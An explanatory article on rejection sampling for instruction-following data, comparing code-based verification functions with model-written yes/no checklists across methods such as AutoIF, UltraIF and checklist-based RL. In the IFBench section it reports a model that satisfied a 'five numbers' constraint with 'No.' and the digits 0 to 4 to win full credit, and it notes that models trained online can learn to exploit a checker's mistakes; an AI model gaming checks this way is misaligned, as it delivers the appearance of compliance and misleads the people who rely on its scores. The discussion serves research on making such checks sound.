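# Filtering instruction-following training data with model-written yes/no questions, compared with checks run by code

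## What rejection sampling is and why it needs a checker

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Developers teach a model to follow instructions largely by training it on instructions paired with good responses, which are expensive to have people write. Rejection sampling is a cheaper way to get them. A model writes several responses to the same instruction, and only the ones that pass a check become training data.

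The quality of that data depends on the check. The check can be a short program that, for instance, counts the words in the response. It can also be a list of yes/no questions about the response, written by one language model and answered by the same model or a different one. Programs are exact but can check only a narrow range of requirements, while questions can cover almost anything but rely on a model to answer them correctly.

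### An instruction in parts

In *UltraIF*, a method for making instruction-following data, An, Sheng and colleagues (2025) discuss the instruction "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books." Suppose we add a requirement that the answer be under 200 words. The basic request is to recommend some books. Each condition on that request is a constraint, meaning a single requirement on the response that can't be split into smaller ones. With the added word limit, the instruction has four constraints, which are that the response uses Shakespeare's tone, recommends ten books, recommends only Chinese books, and stays under 200 words.

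| Constraint | As a yes/no question | What a program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone? | Search for "thee" and "hath", which is not the same thing |
| Ten items | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? | Count the lines of a numbered list, but not books named in running prose |
| Chinese books | Is every recommended book a Chinese book? | Look titles up in a catalogue, if it has one to hand |
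| Length | Is the response under 200 words long? | Count the words |

The tone question comes from An and colleagues, and the other three follow its pattern. "Chinese books" is ambiguous here, since it could mean books in the Chinese language or books by Chinese authors, perhaps in English translation. A very similar example in *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this ambiguity by asking for ten books written in Chinese. When the user doesn't specify, whoever writes the question has to choose one meaning, and the judge (the model that answers the questions) will probably apply it to every response.

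### Sampling and selecting

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and accepting each draw with a probability calculated so that the accepted draws exactly follow the target distribution. The language-model version can't guarantee this because nobody can write down the distribution of good responses, so it uses a fallible check to decide which responses to keep.

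In rejection sampling, as Nathan Lambert describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually choose a set of prompts, generate responses to each from the current model, score them all, and train the model on the best. Lambert describes the method as widely used and poorly documented. Best-of-N sampling, a closely related method, stops after the scoring and gives the user the top response without changing the model.

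Developers can select the "best" responses by rank or by threshold. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes selection by rank. The developers sampled K responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences as a number. Every prompt therefore yields a training example, even when all K responses are poor. *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on training models to reason, describes selection by threshold, in which developers sample several answers to a question and train only on the correct ones. Constraint checks normally work by threshold too. If every candidate for the Shakespeare instruction breaks at least one constraint, the instruction contributes no training examples.

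Drawing several candidates helps because a model that usually fails will sometimes succeed. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval, a set of instructions that code can check, and found that the rate of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts was over 20% higher than the rate of succeeding on a single attempt. On harder prompts, the first attempt usually fails. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on prompts with up to five constraints each. The share of responses that met every constraint ranged from 6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 26% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

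If each attempt has a 6% chance of full success, eight independent attempts would produce at least one fully correct response on about 39% of prompts (1 − 0.94⁸). The real figure is likely to be lower, because successes tend to fall on the same prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models got the same easy prompts right and the same hard ones wrong. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five. Filtered data therefore over-represents easy instructions, and a more accurate check would not correct this.

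To measure what the check contributes, Lambert suggests training one model on the highest-scoring responses and another on the same number picked at random. If the first model is no better than the second, the scores carried no useful signal, and the process amounts to training a model on its own unsorted output.

### What developers do with a verdict

The simplest use of the accepted responses is supervised fine-tuning. The developer shows the model the instruction with an accepted response, and training raises the probability of each token in that response. The developer discards the rejected candidates.

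Preference training also uses the rejected responses. A preference pair consists of a better and a worse response to the same instruction. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to learn from such pairs, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen earlier copy of the model. Pyatkin and colleagues built pairs by matching a response that satisfied all the constraints with one that missed at least one. For the Shakespeare instruction, the better response might meet all four constraints while the worse one lists ten suitable books in flat modern English. Training on that pair gives the model an example of failure, which fine-tuning on the accepted response alone would not. The two responses can also differ in ways unrelated to the constraints. If the better one happens to be shorter, for example, the model may just learn to be brief.

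Online reinforcement learning has no finished dataset. The model writes new responses throughout training, the check scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Failed responses get low scores instead of being thrown away. Scores can also be partial. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines a setup in which the reward is the share of constraints met, so a response that meets three of four constraints and misses only the tone earns 0.75.

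These uses can follow one another. Meta used rejection sampling alone for the earlier rounds of preference training in *Llama 2*, then added reinforcement learning on top of it. In fine-tuning, the check scores text once, from a model that hasn't been trained against it, while in online training it repeatedly scores a model that is adapting to it. The model can then learn to repeat mistakes that the check scores highly.

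### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can accept a response that violates a constraint or reject one that meets it. Suppose a candidate response recommends ten Chinese novels in ordinary modern English, except for opening with "Hark!" and signing off with "fare thee well". This violates the tone constraint, so if the judge answers yes to the tone question, that is a false acceptance.

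Now suppose another candidate is in Shakespearean style and has 195 words in a numbered list. A program that splits the text at every space will count "1." through "10." as words, get a total of 205, and fail the response, which is a false rejection. Either kind of checker can make either error. A judge can also miscount, and a program that counts numbered lines will pass a list that names the same novel twice.

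The two error rates have different denominators. If 40 of 100 candidates miss the tone and the judge passes 6 of those 40, its false acceptance rate is 15%. If it fails 3 of the 60 that do have the tone, its false rejection rate is 5%. Its overall accuracy of 91% looks respectable, even though it passes roughly one in seven bad responses.

For fine-tuning, false acceptance is usually worse than false rejection, because it trains the model on a wrong response. A false rejection only loses a candidate, which the developer can replace by sampling another. False rejections do more harm with preference pairs, because a good response that the check rejects may become the worse half of a pair, and training then pushes the model away from it.

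Reducing one error often increases the other, even when code does the checking. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make an exact text match fail. The paper therefore adds a second, loose score. The program checks eight versions of the response, with the formatting marks, the first line and the last line removed in every combination, and passes the response if any version complies.

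The loose score corrects the false rejection in the cake example. But it would also pass a 210-word answer to the Shakespeare instruction if the first line had 15 words, because the remaining 195 words are under the limit. GPT-4's score rose from 76.9% of prompts to 79.3% under the loose rule, but these figures don't show how much of the rise came from correcting false rejections and how much from new false acceptances. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

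### From grading models to choosing their training data

Both kinds of check began as ways to grade finished models. Four test sets recur in the research.

| Test set | What it contains | Who grades |
|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (2023) | 820 instructions, built up one constraint at a time to a maximum of five | A GPT-4 judge for open-ended tasks, rules for closed ones |
| IFEval (2023) | 541 prompts using 25 types of constraint | Programs |
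| InFoBench (2024) | 500 instructions split into 2,250 yes/no questions | A GPT-4 judge |
| IFBench (2025) | 300 prompts using 58 further types of constraint | Programs |

Zhou and colleagues limited IFEval to instructions that a simple program could verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for deciding whether a response complies. The resulting benchmark was easy to run and reproducible, but by mid-2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters, according to Pyatkin and colleagues.

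Their explanation was overfitting to the 25 types, and IFBench was their test of it. It uses constraints that models were unlikely to have practised, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50%. (An unrelated test set for reward models, which *VerIF* uses, is also called IFBench.)

IFBench is still widely used in late 2026, but its programs check only the constraints, so a reply can pass without properly answering the request. Yoon and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question with the added constraint that the answer include exactly five numbers. It replied with "No." and the digits 0 to 4, and received full credit. Three judge models rated the reply as an answer to the question and gave it an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer without the constraint.

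The judge-graded test sets cover the instructions that IFEval left out. For *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), human experts broke each instruction into yes/no questions, and a model's score is the share of questions answered yes. In a trial with 50 instructions, three experts comparing models agreed with one another much more when they answered these questions than when they rated each response from 1 to 5 (0.53 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). An early version of GPT-4 answering the same questions matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time and cost about $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts. This is decent evidence for the question format, though from a small sample. Experts wrote all the questions, so the trial provides no evidence about model-written ones.

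FollowBench measures how many constraints a model can handle at once. Jiang and colleagues checked its judge on 100 cases and found 88% agreement with the human majority, slightly above the 85% agreement among the humans. They report two scores. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions on which a response meets every constraint, which is the standard a filter applies when it keeps only flawless candidates. The soft satisfaction rate is the share of individual constraints met. A response to the Shakespeare instruction that misses only the tone scores zero on the hard measure and three quarters on the soft one. With five constraints, GPT-4 scored 62% on the hard measure and 72% on the soft one.

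Researchers began using code checks to filter training data, as well as to grade responses, in 2024. In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) used IFEval's idea of the verifiable instruction but had a language model write the checking programs. They used these programs to select responses for fine-tuning and sort others into preference pairs. In early 2025, An and colleagues began filtering with yes/no questions, citing InFoBench as their inspiration. They had a model write one question per constraint and used the answers to filter candidate responses.

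They presented this as a way to cover constraints that handcrafted, code-checkable rules miss, such as Shakespeare's tone. Dong and colleagues had already partly answered that objection to code checks. In their experiments, training on instructions that code can check also improved how models handled more complex instructions that simple code cannot check. If that improvement is large enough, a filter may not need to cover every constraint that users care about.

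## Checking constraints with code

A verification function is a short program that takes a response and returns true if the response meets a constraint and false if it doesn't. For the 200-word limit in the Shakespeare instruction, two lines of Python do the work:

```python
import re

def under_200_words(response):
    text = re.sub(r"^\s*\d+\.\s", "", response, flags=re.MULTILINE)
    return len(text.split()) < 200
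```

The first line inside the function deletes the "1." or "2." that opens each item in a numbered list, so they don't count as words. The second line splits the remaining text at spaces and line breaks, counts the pieces and compares the total with 200. The programmer still has to make some choices, which the code then applies to every candidate in the same way. This version counts "well-known" as one word, and it rejects a response of exactly 200 words because the instruction said "under".

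### From word counts to tone

The ten-book constraint looks just as simple, since it is also about a number. But a program can't count books until something has found them in the text. The obvious function counts numbered lines instead:

```python
def ten_numbered_lines(response):
    return len(re.findall(r"^\s*\d+\.\s", response, flags=re.MULTILINE)) == 10
```

This rejects ten good recommendations in bullet points or running prose, and it accepts a list whose tenth item is "Happy reading!"

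One remedy is to change the constraint so that a function can check it, for instance by asking for a numbered list with one book per line. In one constraint, Pyatkin and colleagues ask for two paragraphs separated by three asterisks, so the function only has to split the text at the asterisks. However, few users write instructions like these.

Another remedy is to give part of the job to a language model. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents follow instructions, sorts constraints into three types: those code can check directly, those code can check after a model has extracted the relevant content, and those only a model can assess. "Ten books" belongs in the second group. A model would list the titles, and a program would remove duplicates and count what is left. The counting is exact, but the result is wrong whenever the model misses a title or invents one.

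Shakespeare's tone belongs in the last group. A function could search for "thee" and "hath", but it would pass modern prose that ends with "fare thee well" and fail a good pastiche that contains neither word. A longer word list would have the same problem. A developer could train a classifier on Shakespeare's plays, but the classifier would be a model making a judgement, with its own error rate.

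### How AutoIF writes and tests its functions

Writing functions by hand is slow, so in 2024 Dong and colleagues had a language model write them, using a method they named AutoIF. (In their paper "instruction" means what is called a constraint here, and "query" means the request.)

AutoIF started with hand-written constraints, of which the paper lists 36, such as answering in a haiku or using no words that contain the letter E. A supervising model, which carries out most of the steps in AutoIF, then wrote variants of these. Its instructions were to write constraints on format rather than style that a Python function could easily evaluate. An instruction to answer like a character from a Shakespearean play was one of the prompt's examples of what not to write. The boundary was not clear-cut, since the prompt also ruled out working a famous historical quotation into the answer, while the hand-written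 list included working in a famous film quotation.

For each constraint, the supervising model wrote several verification functions and a set of test cases. A test case is a sample response with the verdict that a correct function should return, such as a 150-word text and "true" for the 200-word limit. No person had checked the functions or the tests, so AutoIF used each to check the other. It kept a function only if it ran without errors and gave the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and it kept a test case only if more than half of the functions gave the expected verdict. If no function or no test case survived, AutoIF dropped the constraint.

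This cross-validation works like a majority vote, so it removes outliers but not mistakes that most of the functions share. Suppose the model writes five functions for the 200-word limit, and four of them wrongly allow exactly 200 words. A test case that pairs a 200-word response with the correct verdict, "false", would agree with only one of the five, so AutoIF would discard the test and keep the faulty functions.

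The next step, back-translation, checks whether a function tests the right thing. The supervising model read each surviving function and wrote the constraint the code seemed to enforce. A smaller model, trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, compared this constraint with the original one. Dong and colleagues removed only the contradictions, about 15% of the total, so a function that tests something loosely related to the original constraint could remain.

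They then paired each constraint with 16 random requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and sampled eight responses to each pairing. They kept a response if it passed more than half of the functions meant to test its constraint, which is another majority vote.

Random pairing produces some absurd combinations, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words. To remove them, the supervising model scored how well the constraint, request and response fitted together on a scale from 1 to 10, and Dong and colleagues dropped any combination below 8. A response therefore needed a score of at least 8 from a language model as well as passing the code checks, although they describe AutoIF as turning the validation of training data into code verification.

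### Pass rates and ablations

Dong and colleagues ran the pipeline with three supervising models. The pass rates below are for the 1-to-10 scoring, not for the verification functions.

| Supervising model | Pass rate | Samples before quality control | Fine-tuning examples | Score on a coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 85,000 | 15,000 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28% | 123,000 | 10,000 | 73.9 |
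| GPT-4 | 34% | 210,000 | 25,000 | 87.5 |

The pass rate rises with the coding score, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the supervising model's coding ability substantially affects data quality. Three models are weak evidence for this, especially since GPT-4 was the strongest of them at most things. Each supervising model also marked its own data, so a higher pass rate could mean more lenient marking. The share of samples that became fine-tuning examples follows a different order, at about 18% for Llama, 8% for Qwen and 12% for GPT-4.

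A comparison with the same student model is more informative. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model met every constraint on 43.6% of IFEval prompts under the loose rule. Training on data from Qwen2 72B raised this to 46.6%, and training on data from GPT-4, the stronger supervisor, raised it to 59.5%. Code can check IFEval's constraints, whereas FollowBench has a broader mix and uses a judge model to grade its open-ended tasks. GPT-4's data had no such advantage on FollowBench, where the student scored 55.7% with it and 56.6% with Qwen's.

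Dong and colleagues also removed the quality steps one at a time, using Qwen2 72B as the supervisor.

| Removed step | Change on IFEval | Change on FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Scoring by the model | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Cross-validation | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| All quality steps | −2.2 | −2.6 |

Training with every step included raised the student's IFEval score by 3.0 points, so quality control accounts for most of that gain. The differences between steps are too small to rank them with confidence, since 0.8 points is about four of IFEval's 541 prompts. Still, the model's scoring seems to have mattered about as much as cross-validating the code.

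When Dong and colleagues raised the minimum accuracy for functions, they had less data, but the models trained on it performed better. Requiring responses to pass a larger share of their functions also helped, but performance peaked at 80% and fell beyond that. They attribute the peak to a trade-off between data quality and quantity. False rejections may also have contributed, because if a response must pass every function, a single faulty one can cause a good response to be rejected.

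### Mistakes in model-written functions

Some faulty functions got through. Dong and colleagues print one for "under twenty words" that accepts exactly twenty, the same kind of error as in the 200-word example above.

A worse case is their function for checking that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA. It compares the last character of each line instead of the last sound, and it tests for AAABB. The verse printed with it ends its lines with "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course", which is not AABBA. The function still returns true, because the first three lines end in commas and the last two in full stops, which fits AAABB.

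Two other examples pair a response with a function that rejects it. In one, each word must have a higher Scrabble score than the word before. The function correctly rejects the response "Sky Rain Wind Storm", whose words score 10, 4, 8 and 7. In the other, the response must consist of four-word sentences in the vocabulary of weather forecasts. The function first checks that the total number of words is a multiple of four, and it rejects the response because one sentence has five words, which brings the total to 33. Almost any real forecast would fail the next check, which allows only 15 different words, such as "sunny" and "rain". Presumably both responses survived because they passed other functions for the same constraints.

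These are a handful of illustrations, so they don't give an error rate. *VerIF* gives a more positive report of the functions that a later Qwen model wrote for the paper's training data. A manual check of the code found "nearly no errors". Those functions cover length, keywords and simple formats, which are much easier to code than rhyme. Even so, one sample function in the paper's prompt, meant to check that the word "huge" appears three times, also counts "hugely" because it searches for the four letters. A lenient reviewer might not call that an error.

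*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) takes a simpler approach, with no test cases or back-translation. It prompts the model to write a function only when the model is highly confident that code can verify the requirement exactly. It then converts the function's verdict to 0 or 100 and averages it with a judge's score. If a faulty function gives 0 to a response that the judge scores at 90, the response gets 45 instead of 0. However, averaging also halves the influence of a correct function when the judge is wrong.

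### Speed and consistency

Once a function is correct, running it takes almost no computing time. An ordinary processor can count the words in 512 responses in well under a second. In *VerIF*, which trains models with both code and a judge, the 32-billion-parameter judge took about three minutes to grade each batch of 512 responses on eight high-end graphics processors, roughly 80% of the time for each training step.

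A function also returns the same verdict each time it checks the same response. A judge that samples its answers may not, so *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* averages 25 scores from its judge for every item. Updating the model behind a judge can change how the judge scores responses, but it doesn't affect a function, so developers can compare the function's results from different months. However, a function that miscounts will make the same error in every response with the same feature, and averaging repeated runs won't correct it.

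Code is also more accurate than a judge on the constraints that suit it. *VerIF* tested both on picking which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke only length, format or keyword constraints, code was right 61% of the time and the judge 32%. When it broke only style or content constraints, code was right 13% of the time and the judge 48%. Three of these four figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because a check that scores both responses equally gets no credit.

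### How many constraints code can check

How useful code is as a filter depends on how many of an instruction's constraints it can check. *VerIF* gives one estimate, based on its dataset, VerInstruct, which contains 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Length and keyword constraints, which code can check, make up 22.3% of the constraints, and the other 77.7% concern style, content or format. The 22.3% figure probably understates what code can check. *VerIF* counts all format constraints as unsuitable for code because some of them are, such as requirements for a hierarchical structure.

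*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) provides a second count, based on about 5,000 prompts from the same dataset. A separate extraction procedure found 8,887 constraints that code can check, or 1.78 per prompt. If those prompts have the usual 6.2 constraints each, code can check about 29% of them. Roughly two thirds of the checkable constraints concern whether particular words appear in the response or in a particular place, such as the start of a paragraph. The rest concern the number of paragraphs, words, sentences or lines.

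Neither figure is a reliable guide to real users' requests. A language model derived most of VerInstruct's constraints from existing responses, and scripts added the length and keyword constraints, so the proportions partly reflect what the developers chose to add. WildChecklists, the dataset from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, would give a better estimate. Its 130,000 instructions come from real conversations with chatbots, and its checklist items include a program wherever the model judged that one would work. For now, a quarter to three tenths is a fair estimate for VerInstruct and only a rough guess for anything else.

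If the true share is close to that, a filter that uses only code leaves many constraints unchecked. For example, code might be able to check only two of an instruction's six constraints. If responses meet each of the other four 90% of the time, independently, then about a third of the responses that pass the filter will still break at least one constraint (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). Code also doesn't check whether the response answers the request.

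### Wider sets of constraints

By 2025 most work on code-checkable constraints still relied on IFEval's 25 types. Along with the IFBench test set, Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain, which has 29 new types for training, each with a verification function that people wrote or curated. They meant to keep the two sets separate, so that a model could train on IFTrain without training on the test constraints, but at least one constraint is in both: including a given keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence. The training constraints are meant as building blocks for skills that models lacked, mainly copying, counting and formatting. One requires the model to copy the text between two character positions in the request. Others require it to put every word in square brackets, or to use no lowercase word more than a specified number of times.

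This approach produces fewer checks than AutoIF, but more reliable ones. A few people can inspect 29 functions closely, but nobody could do the same for the more than 10,000 instructions that Dong and colleagues say AutoIF can produce. Pyatkin and colleagues got variety from their small set by combining constraints and changing the numbers in them. They took requests from an existing training dataset and added one or more constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory pairs. The released version has 95,373 prompts with up to five constraints each, and Yoon and colleagues were still using it for training in October 2026.

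The list of conflicts covers clashes between two constraints, but not constraints that clash with the request, which AutoIF's scoring step was meant to catch. For the IFBench test prompts, people checked that each constraint suited its request.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested which features of the training constraints mattered. Models trained on limits from a different range than the test's, for example a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did consistently worse than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts never have more than three. Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints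 hurt IFEval scores the most, while leaving out those on capital letters or format made almost no difference.

Code that checks more types of constraint doesn't necessarily come closer to testing what users want. Pyatkin and colleagues collected ideas from users and wrote their own, but for their benchmark, IFBench, they kept only constraints that were easy to pair with a Python function. They acknowledge that some of the resulting constraints seem contrived and that many real constraints have no easily verifiable answer. Some IFBench constraints also need more than a simple check, and the resources they rely on introduce errors. A function needs a list of names to test whether a response mentions five different people's names, a tool that labels parts of speech to test whether it starts with a verb, and a pronunciation dictionary to test whether it alternates between words with odd and even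 numbers of syllables.

Work from 2026 tends to use code to check the parts of an instruction that suit it and a model to check the rest. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* combines code checks with model-written criteria for meaning and quality. *LIFT* (October 2026) sends verifiable constraints to code and everything else to a judge. One constraint that goes to the judge requires Python code to compute reaction rates from a rate equation. A program could easily confirm that the response contains a block of Python, but not that the block computes reaction rates.

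## Writing the yes/no questions

Before a judge can check a constraint, someone has to turn it into a yes/no question. A training set can need hundreds of thousands of these questions, so developers usually have a language model write them. The wording matters because the judge answers the question as written, even if the user meant something else.

In UltraIF, An and colleagues first had a model split real users' instructions into requests and constraints and write yes/no questions. They then used the results to train a second model, UltraComposer, which adds a constraint to any instruction and writes the matching question.

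### Splitting an instruction

The instructions came from ShareGPT, the collection of chatbot conversations that AutoIF also used. Llama 3.1 70B listed each instruction's constraints under five headings: content, numbers, style, format and language. For each constraint, it also wrote a simplified instruction that omits only that constraint. In a second prompt, the model received the full instruction and one constraint, and had to write a question about that constraint alone.

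The instruction "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books" splits as follows, with the first row taken from An and colleagues.

| Constraint | Simplified instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Recommend me ten Chinese books. | Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone? |
| Ten items | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me some Chinese books. | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? |
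| Chinese books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten books. | Is every recommended book a Chinese book? |

Some phrases that look like constraints are only part of the content the user wants. If a user asks for a story about a clerk who must write a letter in under 100 words, the limit applies to the clerk's letter, not to the response. The prompt therefore lets the model return an empty string for such phrases.

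About 52,000 conversations yielded roughly 200,000 examples. The questions went into the next stage as the model wrote them, without anything like the test cases AutoIF runs on its functions.

### Adding constraints with UltraComposer

An and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, called UltraComposer, to reverse the split. Given a simplified instruction, the model is trained to produce the original instruction and the question for the missing constraint. For example, given "Recommend me ten Chinese books", it is trained to add the request for Shakespeare's tone and write the question that checks for it. After training, it can also add constraints and write the matching questions for instructions that nobody has split.

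For variety, UltraComposer was trained on constraints that real users had written, rather than on a short hand-written list like AutoIF's. It also takes the request as input when it adds constraints, whereas AutoIF paired requests and constraints at random. An and colleagues argue that this makes it unnecessary to check separately for conflicts between the request and its constraints.

UltraComposer can be run repeatedly to stack constraints, with each round's output instruction becoming the next round's input. Each round adds a constraint to the instruction and a question to its list. Starting from "Recommend some books", three rounds might specify the number, then the country, then the tone, and the final instruction would have three questions. Three rounds worked best in the fine-tuning experiments.

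Here are three of the published examples, with the first two questions shortened.

| Request | Added constraint | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a Merkle tree (a data structure used in blockchains) | To a 10-year-old | Could a 10-year-old understand the explanation? |
| Describe the opening scene of a horror film | In the style of a gothic horror author | Does the response have the dark, eerie atmosphere of gothic horror? |
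| What is the meaning of life? | In 5 paragraphs | Is the response to the question explained in exactly 5 paragraphs? |

Code could have answered the last question by splitting the response at blank lines and counting the pieces, but UltraIF sends every question to the judge. The horror question is about atmosphere, while the instruction was to write in an author's style, so a frightening scene in the prose of a modern thriller would pass.

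UltraComposer writes questions for the constraints it adds, but not for those already in the instruction. In another published example, a user planning a trip to Okinawa from April 7th to 10th asks what to do there, and UltraComposer adds a focus on nature, food and local culture. The question covers only that focus, so a response that recommended a festival in August could pass.

Stacking carries a similar risk because UltraComposer rewrites the whole instruction in every round. It could change "ten books" to "a few books" while adding the tone. The question about ten books would stay on the list, and good responses would fail it.

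### What a good checklist needs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* calls its training method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). The paper says a response should be acceptable if and only if the answer to every question on its checklist is yes. The checklist must therefore be comprehensive, and the instruction must entail each question (the paper calls such questions "natural"). The questions should also be objective and atomic (each testing a single thing), which makes them easier to judge correctly.

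For the Shakespeare instruction with its 200-word limit, good and bad questions might look like this.

| Property | Good question | Bad question | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? | Does the response recommend ten books in Shakespeare's tone? | A "no" doesn't show which constraint failed |
| Objective | Is the whole response in the English of Shakespeare's plays? | Does the response do justice to Shakespeare? | Two careful readers could disagree |
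| Comprehensive | Is every recommended book a Chinese book? | Does the response include Chinese books? | A list with two Chinese books and eight others passes |
| Entailed | Is the response under 200 words long? | Does the response explain why each book is worth reading? | The user didn't ask for this |

Comprehensiveness also depends on the whole list. If the list has no question about length, a 400-word response passes no matter how good the other three questions are.

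Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, add that a question should make sense by itself, because their judge receives only the response and one question, not the instruction. It could answer "Is every recommended book a Chinese book?" but not "Is every book from the country the user asked about?"

These properties can conflict, since making a question less subjective can easily make it more "hackable", and vice versa. The most objective question about tone might be "Does the response use 'thee' or 'thou' at least five times?", which has the same weakness as a keyword search by code. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of nine ways a set of criteria can fail, lists hackable criteria separately from subjective ones.

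Questions can also be split too far. Suppose the user had also asked for each book's author. "Does the response name real Chinese books?" and "Does the response name real Chinese authors?" are both atomic, but a response that credits *Dream of the Red Chamber* to Lu Xun instead of Cao Xueqin passes both. "Does the response credit each book to its actual author?" would catch the mistake. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends "maximum viable atomicity", which means stopping at the smallest unit that is still meaningful, and warns that splitting further can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong.

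The hardest part of writing the questions is covering every requirement in the instruction without adding new ones. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) prompt a model for an exhaustive checklist but tell it to leave out any question that isn't essential, even if a "yes" would suggest a better response. For an instruction to write three bullet points about Paris, one question to leave out is "Is the response engaging?"

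An instruction can imply things it never states. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A checklist based on the literal words would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues have human experts read several responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing the questions.

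### From the instruction or from failures

The simplest way to produce a checklist of yes/no questions is to show a model the instruction and ask it to write them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* calls this the direct method and warns that the questions may do little more than repeat the instruction.

The alternative, the candidate-based method, starts with responses. Four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answer the instruction, so the responses vary in quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then reads them, writes a checklist of all the ways a response could fail, and weights each item from 0 to 100 by importance. If one of the small models answered the Shakespeare instruction with ten books about China by British authors, that answer could prompt the large model to add a question about who wrote the books.

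The paper compares the two methods on instructions from InFoBench. The researchers rated checklists by hand for 50 of the easier instructions, and GPT-4o rated checklists for all 500.

| Quality | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, GPT-4o | Candidate-based, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
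| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Judged the better checklist (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Both sets of ratings favour the candidate-based checklists overall. The researchers preferred them for 28 instructions and the other checklists for 19, with three ties. That difference could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's preference is based on ten times as many instructions. The two sets of ratings disagree on comprehensiveness, although the paper describes the trends as consistent. The researchers rated the candidate-based checklists as more comprehensive, while GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive. It is therefore unclear whether looking at responses fills gaps in a checklist, which is the main reason for doing it.

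The two sets of ratings also disagree about atomicity. The researchers saw a large difference between the methods, while GPT-4o gave both nearly full marks. The instructions differ, which may explain part of this, but models do seem to be poor inspectors of checklists. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in expert-written criteria and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, choosing from eight kinds or "none". It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the untouched sets as sound. (Some of those may have had real faults of their own.)

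Training gives a more practical comparison. The paper used each kind of checklist to train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Trained with direct checklists | 76.9 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Trained with candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

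The candidate-based checklists led on FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, 75.3 to 72.8. They also led by 1.7 points on IFEval, but that gap may be noise, since *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* notes moderate variation between its trained models on that benchmark. The two methods tied on InFoBench. The paper suggests that the candidate-based checklists may have led because their questions are better, or because they contain more that is new to a model that has already had a lot of training on instructions.

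Later work supports using sample responses, with a complication. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the better of two responses. Their test sets included JudgeBench, which contains difficult problems in areas such as maths and coding, and PPE, which contains people's preferences between chatbot answers. The figures are the percentage of correct picks.

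| Judge and test set | No questions | Questions from the instruction alone | Questions written with sample responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 42.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 |
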